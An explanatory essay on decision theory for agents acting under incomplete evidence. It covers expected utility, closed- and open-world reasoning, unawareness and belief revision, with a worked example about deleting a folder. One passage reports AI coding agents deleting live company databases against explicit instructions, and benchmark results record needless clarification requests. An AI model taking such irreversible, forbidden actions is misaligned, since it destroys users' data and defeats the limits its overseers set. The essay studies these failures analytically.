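# Acting on incomplete evidence in an open world, and disclosing what remains uncertain

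## Acting before everything relevant is known

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. An agent here is anything that can deliberate and act: a person, a committee, or software in which a large language model (LLM, a program trained on large amounts of text) searches files, sends messages and runs commands. Outside textbook problems, an agent rarely has a full list of what might be true and what would follow from each choice. A doctor may prescribe before the last test result comes back, and a buyer may sign for a house without seeing inside the walls.

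Such situations are open worlds, where the agent's facts, its list of possibilities, or the conditions for acting well are incomplete and may change. The term can also have narrower technical meanings. In machine learning, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as a setting where a classifier will meet categories absent from its training data. The meaning here is closer to the one in *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026), which calls a task open when the conditions for valid action are still unsettled at the moment of acting. The agent may be unsure what the request means, what evidence counts, which method to use or who has the authority to proceed. For example, a legal assistant can draft a good clause but lack permission to send it.

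### Three ways a situation can be open

In the simplest case, a fact exists but the agent does not have it. For example, someone may know which nurse cannot work nights but not have written it down. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduced 43 planning tasks of the kind an office might delegate, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, and tested four leading LLMs on them. The models' first plans were unworkable on 5 to 28 percent of tasks when every fact was supplied at the start, and on 58 to 98 percent when information was missing.

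A possibility that nobody has thought of is harder to deal with, because the agent does not know what to ask. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Binmore (2017) gives the example of Isaac Newton, whom no one blames for failing to consider that speeds do not simply add near the speed of light. Binmore also counts the credit crunch of 2007–2008 among such surprises. He grants that the experts would have done better if they had tried harder, but thinks no amount of effort would let them consider every possibility in a world that large. Philosophers call this condition unawareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015, revised 2025) treats it as a challenge to every existing theory of how one ought to choose.

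Evidence that is complete and correct when an agent gathers it can also be wrong by the time the agent acts. An airline seat that was free when the agent checked may be taken before it books. Armesto and Kolb's specification for rebooking a business trip accepts airline availability data only if it is less than 15 minutes old.

These gaps call for different remedies. Asking the right person can supply an unrecorded fact, but it will not help much with a possibility that neither person has thought of, and a correct answer may be out of date within days.

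### Small worlds

The best-known formal theory of choice under uncertainty starts from a situation with none of these gaps. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) defines a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and a consequence as anything that may happen to the person choosing. An act assigns one consequence to each state.

His example is a cook making an omelet, with five good eggs already in the bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so the three acts have six possible consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs destroyed. Using the saucer means having to wash it in either case. A small world is a problem like this one, in which someone can list every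 act, state and consequence before choosing.

The scheme can be extended to cover further doubts. A cook who is unsure whether one bad egg spoils a six-egg omelet can split the two states into four. A cook who wonders what happens if the omelet is ruined can replace the act of breaking the egg into the bowl with a plan that includes toast. Taken to its limit, the scheme would have a person choose a single policy now for the whole of life, considering every possible state of the world. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and thought nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. So people reason carefully about a small part of the world instead. Savage had no rule for choosing that part, and believed the choice might come down to judgment and experience.

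How far this limits the theory is disputed. Binmore complains that Savage's successors apply it everywhere, which he compares to using flat geometry on a round earth, where it works for small triangles but fails for large ones. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if it is always feasible to consider the possible consequences of a decision before making it, and large if some possibilities can't be considered until they arise. Binmore would keep the theory as a modelling tool and drop the claim that it is the only rational way to decide.

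Savage's text supports him on the theory's limits, but it also gives a reason to keep using the theory in a large world. Savage treats "crossing a bridge when one comes to it" as setting up a small world at that point and "looking before one leaps" within it. The agent then calculates within a model it chose by judgment, and the arithmetic can be correct even when the model omits what mattered. A related difficulty in artificial intelligence is the frame problem, the task of listing every effect of an action, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes as often impossible.

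### Credence and expected utility

Inside a small world, the agent needs two sets of numbers. One is its credences, the probabilities it gives to claims on its present evidence. A credence need not be a measured frequency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. She may have comprehensive weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far to trust them and whether they fit this day. Another climber with the same statistics could reasonably arrive at a somewhat different credence.

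The other set, utilities, measures how good each outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the standard rule is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose a walker values a dry stroll without an umbrella at 10, a stroll with one at 6 in any weather, and a soaking at 0. If her credence in rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which beats 6. If new evidence raises her credence to 0.5, leaving it at home is worth only 5, so she should carry it even though her tastes haven't changed. The zero is only a reference point, since adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which option she should choose.

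### The unused folder

Suppose a user asks an agent with access to a shared drive to delete a folder, saying that nobody uses it any more. The agent assigns a probability of 0.90 to the folder being unused and 0.10 to its being in use. Deleting it is worth 10 if it is unused, because the drive is tidier and has more free space, and -190 if it is in use, because somebody loses their work. Leaving the folder alone is worth 0 either way.

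| | Folder is unused (credence 0.90) | Folder is in use (credence 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | +10 | −190 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |

A credence of 0.90 is enough if it meets the acceptance threshold, the credence a claim must reach before the agent acts on it. That threshold depends largely on the payoffs.

The table describes a small world and leaves out a good deal. There may be no record of who last opened the folder. An accounting program that nobody in the conversation has thought of might read from it once a year. A colleague might start saving files there ten minutes after the agent looked. The column for a folder in use also covers both a folder that ten people open every day and one that holds a single abandoned draft. Savage made worlds smaller in the same way, by neglecting distinctions between states. He treated dropping a state altogether as a separate matter, and thought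 it might be useful where the person regards that state as virtually impossible.

AI agents have made far worse deletions than this one. Fortune (2025) reported that a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent had been instructed not to proceed without human approval. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes a similar case from 2026, in which an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's production database despite an instruction not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly requested them. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the hosting firm, Railway, later restored the data,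 though the customer had at first believed the backups were gone too.

Both agents lacked permission as well as knowledge. The folder case is simpler because the user has asked for the deletion and only the facts are in doubt. It resembles an example in OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for how its models should behave, in which an assistant misreads a request to tidy up and deletes all the files. OpenAI advises working out which actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking where that seems appropriate.

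### What the agent can do

The table has two rows, but the agent has more than two moves open to it. It can

- act, by deleting the folder now;
- look further, for instance by checking when anyone last opened a file in it;
- ask the user, or the people who might be working in the folder;
- take a reversible step, such as moving the folder to an archive from which anyone can restore it;
- defer, which means postponing the decision while keeping the option of taking it later;
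- abstain, by declining to handle the matter at all;
- escalate, by passing the decision to someone with more knowledge or authority, perhaps the drive's administrator.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) distinguishes three ways of improving the evidence before a choice: acquiring what is missing, transforming what is already there so that it shows what matters, and probing a system to see how it responds. Pulling the access log would be acquisition, and sorting the files by date would be transformation. Renaming the folder for a week to see whether anything breaks would be a probe, and also a reversible step if a week's breakage does no lasting harm.

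People do not always supply a missing fact when asked for it. In 79 sessions with 19 participants, *From Questions to Decisions* found that after an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 percent of human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A simulated user, of the kind developers often use to test agents, left it out only 7 percent of the time. Nineteen people is a small group, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that tests with simulated users overstate how well asking works.

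*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats human attention as scarce and has agents choose among searching, working and asking. In its case study, an agent must choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that can deliver by a deadline its principal never stated. The agent can defer that choice and still make progress. It can search a packet of six documents for the deadline, and it can extract quotes and compute costs, which don't require the deadline.

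Armesto and Kolb propose that an agent choose its next step according to what is missing. It should ask a question when a request is ambiguous, find a fresh source when the current one is stale, and escalate when it lacks approval. Thinking longer helps only once the task is already clear. The proposal is conceptual and has no experiments to support it, but the travel case makes it plausible, because the agent can't learn by searching for flights whether it may spend the money. It can instead hold a fare without buying it, a reversible step that keeps the seat while someone with authority looks at the price.

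The order of actions also matters when one of them cannot be undone. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. Checking availability before cancelling would have taken almost no effort.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

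Leaving the folder alone, the second row of the folder table, is also a decision. LessWrong's *Decision theory* calls this the null action and classes it with all the others, since doing nothing is still one of the ways to act on partial knowledge. In the omelet example, throwing the sixth egg away unopened avoids every risk to the bowl but wastes the egg if it was good. The zero for leaving the folder alone also needs to be justified. If the drive were full and the night's backup were about to fail for lack of space, leaving the folder alone would need a negative value.

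In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that failing to help usually has a downside, though sometimes one worth accepting. Armesto and Kolb similarly call an agent that escalates every case "safe but unusable".

*AgentAbstain* tests whether agents act only when they should. It consists of 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is fit to carry out, and the other differs by a single change that makes acting wrong. An agent earns credit only if it acts on the first and holds back on the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models available in the first half of 2026 got 59.5 percent of the pairs right. The test counts a request for clarification as holding back, so it uses "abstain" more broadly than the list above does.

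### Endless deferral and unaccountable action

An agent can make two opposite mistakes, and one is to put off acting indefinitely. Suppose a homeowner notices a damp patch on the ceiling. One roofer blames the flashing and a second blames the gutter. The homeowner waits for the next heavy rain to see who is right, then for a third quote, then for the dry season. Each delay seems reasonable at the time, but the joist rots in the meantime without anyone having decided to let it.

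The opposite failure is unaccountable action, a choice made for reasons nobody else can check or correct. Suppose a woman clearing her late father's house throws out a box of papers. When her brother asks how she knew they didn't matter, she can only say that they looked old. She may well have been right, but he can't find out whether she opened the box, whether she considered that the deeds might be in it, or whether he should stop her before she gets to the next one.

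## When missing information counts as a "no"

If the sister did look through the box of papers and saw no deeds, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly she looked. Her search would nearly settle the matter if she went through every page, but not if she only lifted the top few sheets. Agents often rely on similar searches. When they don't find something in a record, they must decide whether it doesn't exist or is only missing from the record.

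### Three readings of one gap

Suppose a software company's release record shows that a program called Service F has passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of code one at a time. The company lets a service go live if it has passed those tests and has deployment approval, but the record contains nothing about approval for Service F. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) uses this case to compare three rules for interpreting missing information.

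Under the closed-world assumption, an agent treats a claim as false if it cannot derive the claim from the record, so it concludes that Service F has no approval. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, defined the assumption for databases that answer questions by deduction. An agent that finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that the flight doesn't connect those cities. This saves staff from recording every route an airline lacks. There would be too many to list because, as Reiter observed in *On Reasoning by Default*, an airline does not fly between most pairs of cities. But the rule is safe only if the record has no gaps. If the staff don't know whether the airline flies directly from Vancouver to Chicago and leave the entry out, the agent will conclude that it doesn't.

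The assumption can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the release record shows only that Ana or Ben approved Service F. The agent can't derive that Ana approved it, so it concludes that she didn't. It concludes the same about Ben, and together these conclusions contradict the record. Reiter showed that this can't happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one positive conclusion. The statement that Ana or Ben approved the service isn't a Horn clause because it has two.

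Under the open-world assumption, a claim is unknown if the record neither contains nor implies it. For example, Service F may have an approval that nobody entered. The assumption is a way of reading records, and an agent facing an open world, in the sense used so far, may or may not adopt it.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) uses a sample entry on Marie Curie throughout, and it shows a drawback of each rule. The entry lists only Polish citizenship. If asked whether Curie was Australian, an agent using the closed-world rule correctly answers "no", while one using the open-world rule can only answer "unknown". But Curie was also a French citizen, which the entry omits, so an agent using the closed-world rule would wrongly answer "no" if asked whether she was French.

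Local closure lies between the two. It treats a missing fact as false only if someone has declared the record of that kind of fact complete. If the release office vouches for the completeness of its list of approvals but not of its list of incident notes, the three rules give the following results.

| Rule | No approval on record | No incident note on record |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | Not approved | No incident note exists |
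| Open-world | Unknown | Unknown |
| Local closure (approvals complete) | Not approved | Unknown |

Even a complete list of approvals might not settle whether Service F may go live, because the company's rule gives one sufficient condition and there could be another route, such as an emergency release. *ClosureBench* therefore declares that both the approvals and the permissions to go live are complete in its local version of this case. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) credits the database researchers Motro and Halevy with early forms of such declarations, which apply the closed-world rule to part of a database and the open-world rule to the rest.

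An agent can also establish local closure for itself. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a program that managed files on a computer. After running a command that lists every file in a directory, the program stored the file names and a separate note that the list was complete. To determine later whether a file was in the directory, it checked the names first. If the name was missing, it looked for the note and answered "false" if the note was there and "unknown" if it wasn't. Some actions cancelled a note. After compressing a file, for example, the program no longer had the current length of every file in the directory.

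On a set of 22 problems, these notes cut the number of steps the program executed from 724 to 55, mainly because it stopped looking for things it had already established were not there.

### Conclusions an agent can take back

If the approval for Service F turns up in an email that nobody copied into the register, the agent must withdraw its "no". Ordinary deductive logic does not allow for this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) surveys logics that lack this property. In these logics, a reasoner who hears that Tweety is a bird can infer that Tweety flies, then drop that inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

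The qualification problem, as McCarthy calls it in *Circumscription*, makes it hard for an agent to avoid retractions by checking every condition before it concludes anything. To cross a river in a rowboat, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. Anyone can think of further requirements, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to apply. The deployment rule has the same weakness, because tests and an approval won't be enough if the disk is full or a security certificate expired overnight.

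McCarthy proposes to say that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it. The agent then conjectures that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If it later learns that the boat leaks, those facts can all still be true, but it can no longer conclude that the boat can cross. He argues that this conjecture works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, because by convention a puzzle mentions everything that matters, but someone at a real river should treat it as a hypothesis.

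An agent should record whether somebody entered a "no" or the agent inferred it from missing information. If the agent writes only "not approved", a colleague who later finds the approval email can't tell whether it fills a gap in the record or contradicts a refusal.

McCarthy did not think probabilities would remove the need for this kind of reasoning. People settle on the normal reading of the river story before they have thought of a bridge or a sea monster, let alone assigned either one a probability. This objection is fair when nobody has thought of the possibility, but once the agent has it in mind, probabilities can measure how strongly a missing record counts as evidence, which none of the three rules can do.

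### What a clean log is worth

In the folder case, the agent's credence that the folder is unused is 0.90. Suppose it now reads the drive's access log. The log would show use with probability 0.8 if the folder were in use, and never if it were unused. The log shows no use.

Imagine 1,000 folders like this one. Of these, 900 are unused, and all of those have clean logs. The other 100 are in use, and 80 of them show it, which leaves 20 with clean logs. Out of 920 clean logs, then, 900 belong to unused folders. In terms of probabilities,

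P(unused, given a clean log) = (0.90 × 1) / (0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.2) = 0.90 / 0.92 ≈ 0.978.

The clean log raises the credence from 0.90 to about 0.978. The size of the increase depends on the detection probability *d*, the chance that the log would show use if there were any. The new credence is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × (1 − *d*)).

| Chance that the log would show use, if there were any | Credence that the folder is unused, after a clean log |
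|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.947 |
| 0.8 | 0.978 |
| 0.95 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 1.000 |

The bottom row matches the closed-world rule, under which a missing entry counts as a "no". The top row describes a search that could not have detected use. Suppose the log records only changes to files, and the only possible user is an accounting program that only reads them. The log will then be clean whether or not the program uses the folder, so checking it, however carefully, leaves the credence at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.90.

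Reading the same log twice won't raise the credence either, even if the log can detect use, because the second reading would miss whatever the first one missed. A second log with the same detection rate and failures independent of the first log's would raise the credence again, from 0.978 to about 0.996.

The log must also be less likely to show use when the folder is unused than when it is used. Suppose a backup program opens files at random and leaves entries that look just like a person's. If the log then showed activity with probability 0.8 whether or not anyone used the folder, a clean log would again leave the probability that someone had used it unchanged.

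Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false under plausible assumptions. The LessWrong post *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* uses the example of a suspect who hasn't confessed to explain why the motto can still seem right. Suppose a guilty suspect would confess with probability 0.02 and an innocent one with probability 0.0002. A confession would be strong evidence of guilt, but the lack of one multiplies the odds of innocence by only 0.9998 / 0.98, or about 1.02. As confessions by the guilty become rarer, the effect of silence gets closer to zero, provided a confession remains just as incriminating.

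### How well language models follow the rules

An LLM-based agent may misapply a rule to a record even when it has been told which rule applies. Belardinelli and colleagues tested this with 320 scenarios in eight settings, including hospital access, procurement and robot operations. They posed each scenario under the closed-world, open-world and local rules, making 960 questions. All three versions of a scenario had the same facts, and the prompt stated the rule and listed which kinds of fact were complete. The model had to answer "true", "false" or "unknown".

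The correct answer changes with the rule in 192 scenarios but stays the same in the other 128, because there the record either implies the claim or explicitly denies it. A program that answered "unknown" whenever a fact was missing would never adapt to the rule, yet these easier cases would help it get 70 percent of all the questions right. The benchmark's stricter score therefore counts each of the 192 scenarios as correct only if the model gets all three versions right.

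Overall accuracy ranged from 71.2 to 99.9 percent across six models, and the stricter score ranged from 18.2 to 99.3 percent. The table's fourth column covers questions where a missing fact counts as false under local closure. The last column comes from a variant called Ask/Act, in which the model must approve, deny or request more information. This column gives the share of cases where the model requested information although the record already justified a denial. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

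| Model | All questions correct | All three versions correct | "False" under local closure | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 21.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 0.0 |

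About 41 of Mistral Medium's roughly 42 mistakes per run were failures to answer "false" when the prompt had declared its information on the relevant kind of fact complete. The model often answered "unknown" instead. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly perfectly, so unclear questions probably don't explain the other models' errors.

Two further variants test the same skill in settings closer to an agent's work. SourceScope has 360 questions and splits the evidence between a source that is complete for certain facts and one that is partial. A model can err by refusing to conclude "no" when a fact is missing from the complete source, or by concluding "no" when it is missing from the partial one. Mistral Small made the first mistake in 77 percent of the cases where it was possible. DeepSeek V4 Flash made it in only 5 percent, but made the second in 30 percent.

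ClosureShift consists of 100 three-turn dialogues. In the first turn none of the information is complete, in the second all of it is, and in the third only a smaller set of facts is. In half of the dialogues that smaller set still covers the fact in question, so the answer should remain "false". Nearly every model changed its answer correctly when the rule required a change, but some also changed it when it should have stayed the same. Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97 percent of those cases and Mistral Medium in 33 percent, as though any reduction in what was complete made every missing fact unknown again.

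The harm from each mistake depends on what the missing fact would permit or prevent. If the fact is an approval, wrongly assuming "no" is the cautious mistake because the service stays offline. If the fact is that somebody uses a folder, wrongly assuming "no" leads to the folder being deleted. Needless requests do less harm than that deletion, but they take up people's attention with questions the record has already answered.

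The benchmark's scenarios come from templates and don't vary in wording as people's would, and the models neither ran tools nor acted in a real system. The models came from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta, so the scores do not show how the leading models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI would do. The biggest limit is that the prompt always stated the rule, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can work out for itself whether a source is complete. It also makes the low scores more worrying, because following a stated rule should be easier than that.

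### Finding out what a source covers

Some sources include a statement of completeness, such as the Wikipedia lists and film credits that Razniewski and colleagues cite. Most large databases don't, and they have gaps because the material they were compiled from was incomplete, some documents were unavailable, and extraction software missed facts in the documents it processed.

Without a declaration, the agent can try to estimate the source's recall, the share of the true facts of some kind that it contains. The simplest way is to compare the number of such facts in the source with a known total. In the survey's example, which assumes that Curie received 37 awards, the sample entry lists two, so its recall is about 5 percent. If every award was equally likely to be entered, that 5 percent is the detection probability, and an award's absence from the entry is almost no evidence that Curie didn't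 receive it. If some facts are more likely to be entered than others, the agent needs the recall for the kind it is asking about.

Without a known total, the agent can check a sample. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking and releasing some, then seeing what share of a later catch is marked. Similarly, the agent could take 20 folders that colleagues say they use and count how many appear in the access log. If 16 do, 0.8 is a reasonable estimate of the detection probability. The sample has to come from outside the log, because folders chosen from the log would all appear in it.

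A common shortcut is to assume that if a record contains one fact of a certain kind about a person, it contains all of them. This works well for birthplaces, since each person has only one. It is much less reliable for spouses, and none of the methods in the survey predicts well whether someone had more spouses than the database lists. An agent that stops searching at the first match makes the same assumption.

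Before the agent treats missing information as a "no", it needs to know whether the source is meant to cover this kind of fact for the period in question, how likely the fact was to be entered, and whether anything has changed since. It also needs to know that its search worked, because a mistyped name or a missing permission can return the same empty list as a thorough search that found nothing. The agent can test the search by first looking for something it knows is there.

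## Possibilities the agent has not thought of

An agent can check the log for a colleague's name because it has thought that a colleague might use the folder. But it won't look for an accounting program that reads the folder once a year if it hasn't thought that such a program might exist.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. People can be unaware of a possibility because they lack the concept, as early industrialists lacked the concept of a global greenhouse effect, or because they know about it but don't think of it at the time. When Iceland got its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as a workable alternative. Choosing hydropower was arguably right, but the people who chose it were unaware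 of one of the best reasons for it, which was to avoid the greenhouse gas emissions from burning coal.

### Why unawareness is not a low probability

A possibility the agent has not thought of affects its decision differently from one it considers very unlikely. Suppose the agent has thought of the accounting program and gives it a credence of 0.01. If deleting the folder would then lose 190 units of utility, the program contributes 0.01 × −190 = −1.9 to the expected utility of deleting. If the agent hasn't thought of the program, it contributes nothing, however large the loss.

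A low credence can also grow. If an agent gives a possibility a credence of 0.001 and then finds evidence 1,000 times more likely under it than under the alternatives, the credence rises to about 0.5. The same evidence can't raise the credence of a possibility the agent hasn't thought of, because ordinary updating only moves probability among the possibilities it already considers. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010) describes this as a universe of possibilities that can only shrink as information arrives.

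The agent's credences add up to 1 whether or not its list of possibilities is complete, so it cannot detect an omission from them. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) apply this point to AI agents in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*. They argue that when an agent's picture of its task leaves out something important, its uncertainty estimates express well-calibrated confidence in the wrong picture. An agent that asks for help only when its confidence is low will therefore not ask in these cases.

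### Can an agent know that its list is complete?

In *Knowing that you do not know everything*, Rathke (2026) argues that a rational agent cannot know whether she knows everything. The argument uses a set Ω of all possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, so "a colleague uses the folder" is the set of states in which a colleague uses it. For any event E, KE is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has occurred, and ¬KE is the set of states in which she doesn't. Rathke makes two assumptions about K.

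- Truth: the agent knows only what is true, so KE lies inside E.
- Monotonicity: if E lies inside F, then KE lies inside KF. An agent who knows that a colleague opened the folder on Monday also knows that a colleague opened it.

Every event lies inside Ω, so by Monotonicity every state in which the agent knows something lies inside KΩ. Rathke therefore treats ¬KΩ, the states outside KΩ, as beyond the agent's knowledge. The agent can't know that she is in one of those states. By Truth, K¬KΩ, the set of states in which she would know this, lies inside ¬KΩ. By Monotonicity, it also lies inside KΩ, because ¬KΩ is part of Ω. No state is both inside and outside KΩ, so K¬KΩ is empty.

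Suppose there are three states: nobody uses the folder, a colleague uses it, or a program reads it. The agent can process only the first two, so she knows only the part of any event that falls within them. Then ¬KΩ contains only the program state, and her knowledge of ¬KΩ is empty. If she could process all three states, ¬KΩ would itself be empty, and so would her knowledge of it. Rathke concludes that she can't tell these two cases apart by introspection. Learning about the program would show her that she hadn't known everything before, but not whether she was still missing something.

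The conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows only that the agent cannot know she is outside KΩ. The claim that she also can't know she is inside it is Rathke's interpretation of the two empty results. "Everything" also can't mean every fact, because someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed knows that there is a fact she doesn't know, and both assumptions allow this. Because KΩ contains everything the agent could know, an agent outside it knows nothing at all, which is an odd description of someone who has only overlooked a program.

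The Truth assumption rules out false beliefs, and Monotonicity requires the agent to know every implication of what she knows. Many models of knowledge also assume that KΩ equals Ω. Rathke does not, because that would rule out any gap from the start. If we add this assumption, the theorem still holds but implies only that the agent can't know an impossible event.

The theorem does not cover credences. An agent whose last ten plans all ran into surprises may be nearly certain that the eleventh omits something. It still can't find the omission by inspecting its own list, but it may be able to allow for one.

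### Adding "something else" to the list

A catch-all is an extra entry in the agent's list of possibilities that stands for whatever the agent has left out. The most ambitious version covers every other way the world might be. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent could make sense of this version, because defining everything outside its list would require some grasp of the complete set of possibilities. They prefer a modest catch-all, which stands for possibilities the agent can't specify but suspects it may have missed. For example, someone going to a film festival can look forward to discovering a new genre without knowing what it will be.

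An agent can include a catch-all for unforeseen possibilities in an expected-utility calculation only if she gives it a probability and a payoff. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who estimates how likely she is to meet something inexplicable and how good or bad that would be, but can't describe what the world would be like afterwards.

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) shows how such numbers can change a choice. A patient can take an established medicine or a new one that did better in tests. Each can succeed or fail, which gives four states. Adding a third outcome, "none of the above", to stand for an unforeseen side effect raises the number of states to nine. The patient thinks only the new medicine could have such a side effect.

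Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old medicine works with probability 0.60. The new one works with probability 0.68, fails with probability 0.27 and does something else with probability 0.05. If *u* is the utility of that unknown outcome, the new medicine is worth 0.68 + 0.05*u*, which is more than 0.60 if *u* is above −1.6. The patient can't learn from the test results whether it is. In Karni and Vierø's model, *u* expresses how the person feels about the unknown, from fear to excitement. That describes how people choose, but an agent acting for somebody else can't use it to determine what value *u* should have.

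The probability is sometimes easier to estimate. The Good–Turing estimate takes the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once as the probability that the next observation will be new. If a company has records of 200 outages and 12 of them had a cause that appears only once in the records, the estimated chance that the next outage has a cause not yet on record is 12/200, or 6 percent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses this estimate in its mathematics, and *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) uses it to help a classifier allow for labels it has never seen. The method assumes that the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source. It doesn't help with a one-off decision, and even for outages it doesn't estimate how much damage the new cause will do.

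Discoveries don't always make the catch-all smaller. As Karni and Vierø point out, each region explorers charted left less of the Earth unknown, but the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions nobody could have asked before.

Despite these difficulties, a rough catch-all can justify caution that the listed outcomes alone would not. Steele and Stefánsson discuss spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet, which nobody has tried on the scale needed. Even if the known outcomes favoured spraying on balance, an agent that expected bad surprises could maximize expected utility by rejecting it.

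### When a new possibility turns up

The agent may later learn of a possibility it had missed, and it then needs to assign credences over a longer list of possibilities. Karni and Vierø propose a rule they call reverse Bayesianism. The agent lowers its credences in the old possibilities to make room for the new one, while keeping the ratios between the old credences the same.

Suppose the agent had a credence of 0.90 that nobody was using the folder and 0.10 that a colleague was. It now realizes that the accounting program might be using it, and gives that possibility 0.05. The other two possibilities share the remaining 0.95 in their old ratio of nine to one.

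| | Before | After, if the program gets 0.05 | After, if the program gets 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.72 |
| A colleague uses it | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.08 |
| A program reads it | – | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Both of the later columns obey the rule. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) observes that reverse Bayesianism doesn't fully determine the new probabilities. The agent must find the 0.05 or the 0.20 some other way, and for the folder that number may matter more than the ratio.

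People seem to follow the rule in simple cases. In experiments where something unforeseen happened, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*) found no systematic departure from the rule when the new situation contained elements of the old one. When the whole regime might have changed, though, participants eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one. An earlier version of the study, *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, also reports that participants did not seem to expect an unknown event beforehand.

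Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that a rational agent needn't follow the rule, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and you become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which you hadn't considered. An affair now seems less likely compared with their being warm friends, so the ratio has reasonably changed. Special relativity similarly changed how confident physicists were in different claims about the speed of light.

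Those examples add a new alternative, but splitting an old one can have the same effect. In another of their cases, you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, with a credence of 0.5 in each. Then you realize that the language might be easy or hard. You think the cinema's owner prefers simple films, so you give easy language a credence of 0.8. You also associate easy language with thrillers, so you think a film is a thriller with probability 0.7 if its language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. Your credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the ratio of your credence in a thriller to your credence in a comedy rises from 1 to about 1.6.

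A defender could reply that you already knew about the owner and were only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the inference also depended on the difficulty of the language, which you didn't have in mind. Another defence divides the change into two steps. The ratios stay fixed when the agent becomes aware of something new, and change only when it then learns something. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since nothing happens between the steps for the agent to learn from. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages in response to other counterexamples, but argues that philosophers need a theory of how awareness changes before they can state a rule for the new credences.

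Some economists have loosened the rule instead. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out old possibilities as well as add new ones. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent who even slightly doubts her original probabilities may switch to a different set when she becomes aware of something new, and so may not appear to follow the rule.

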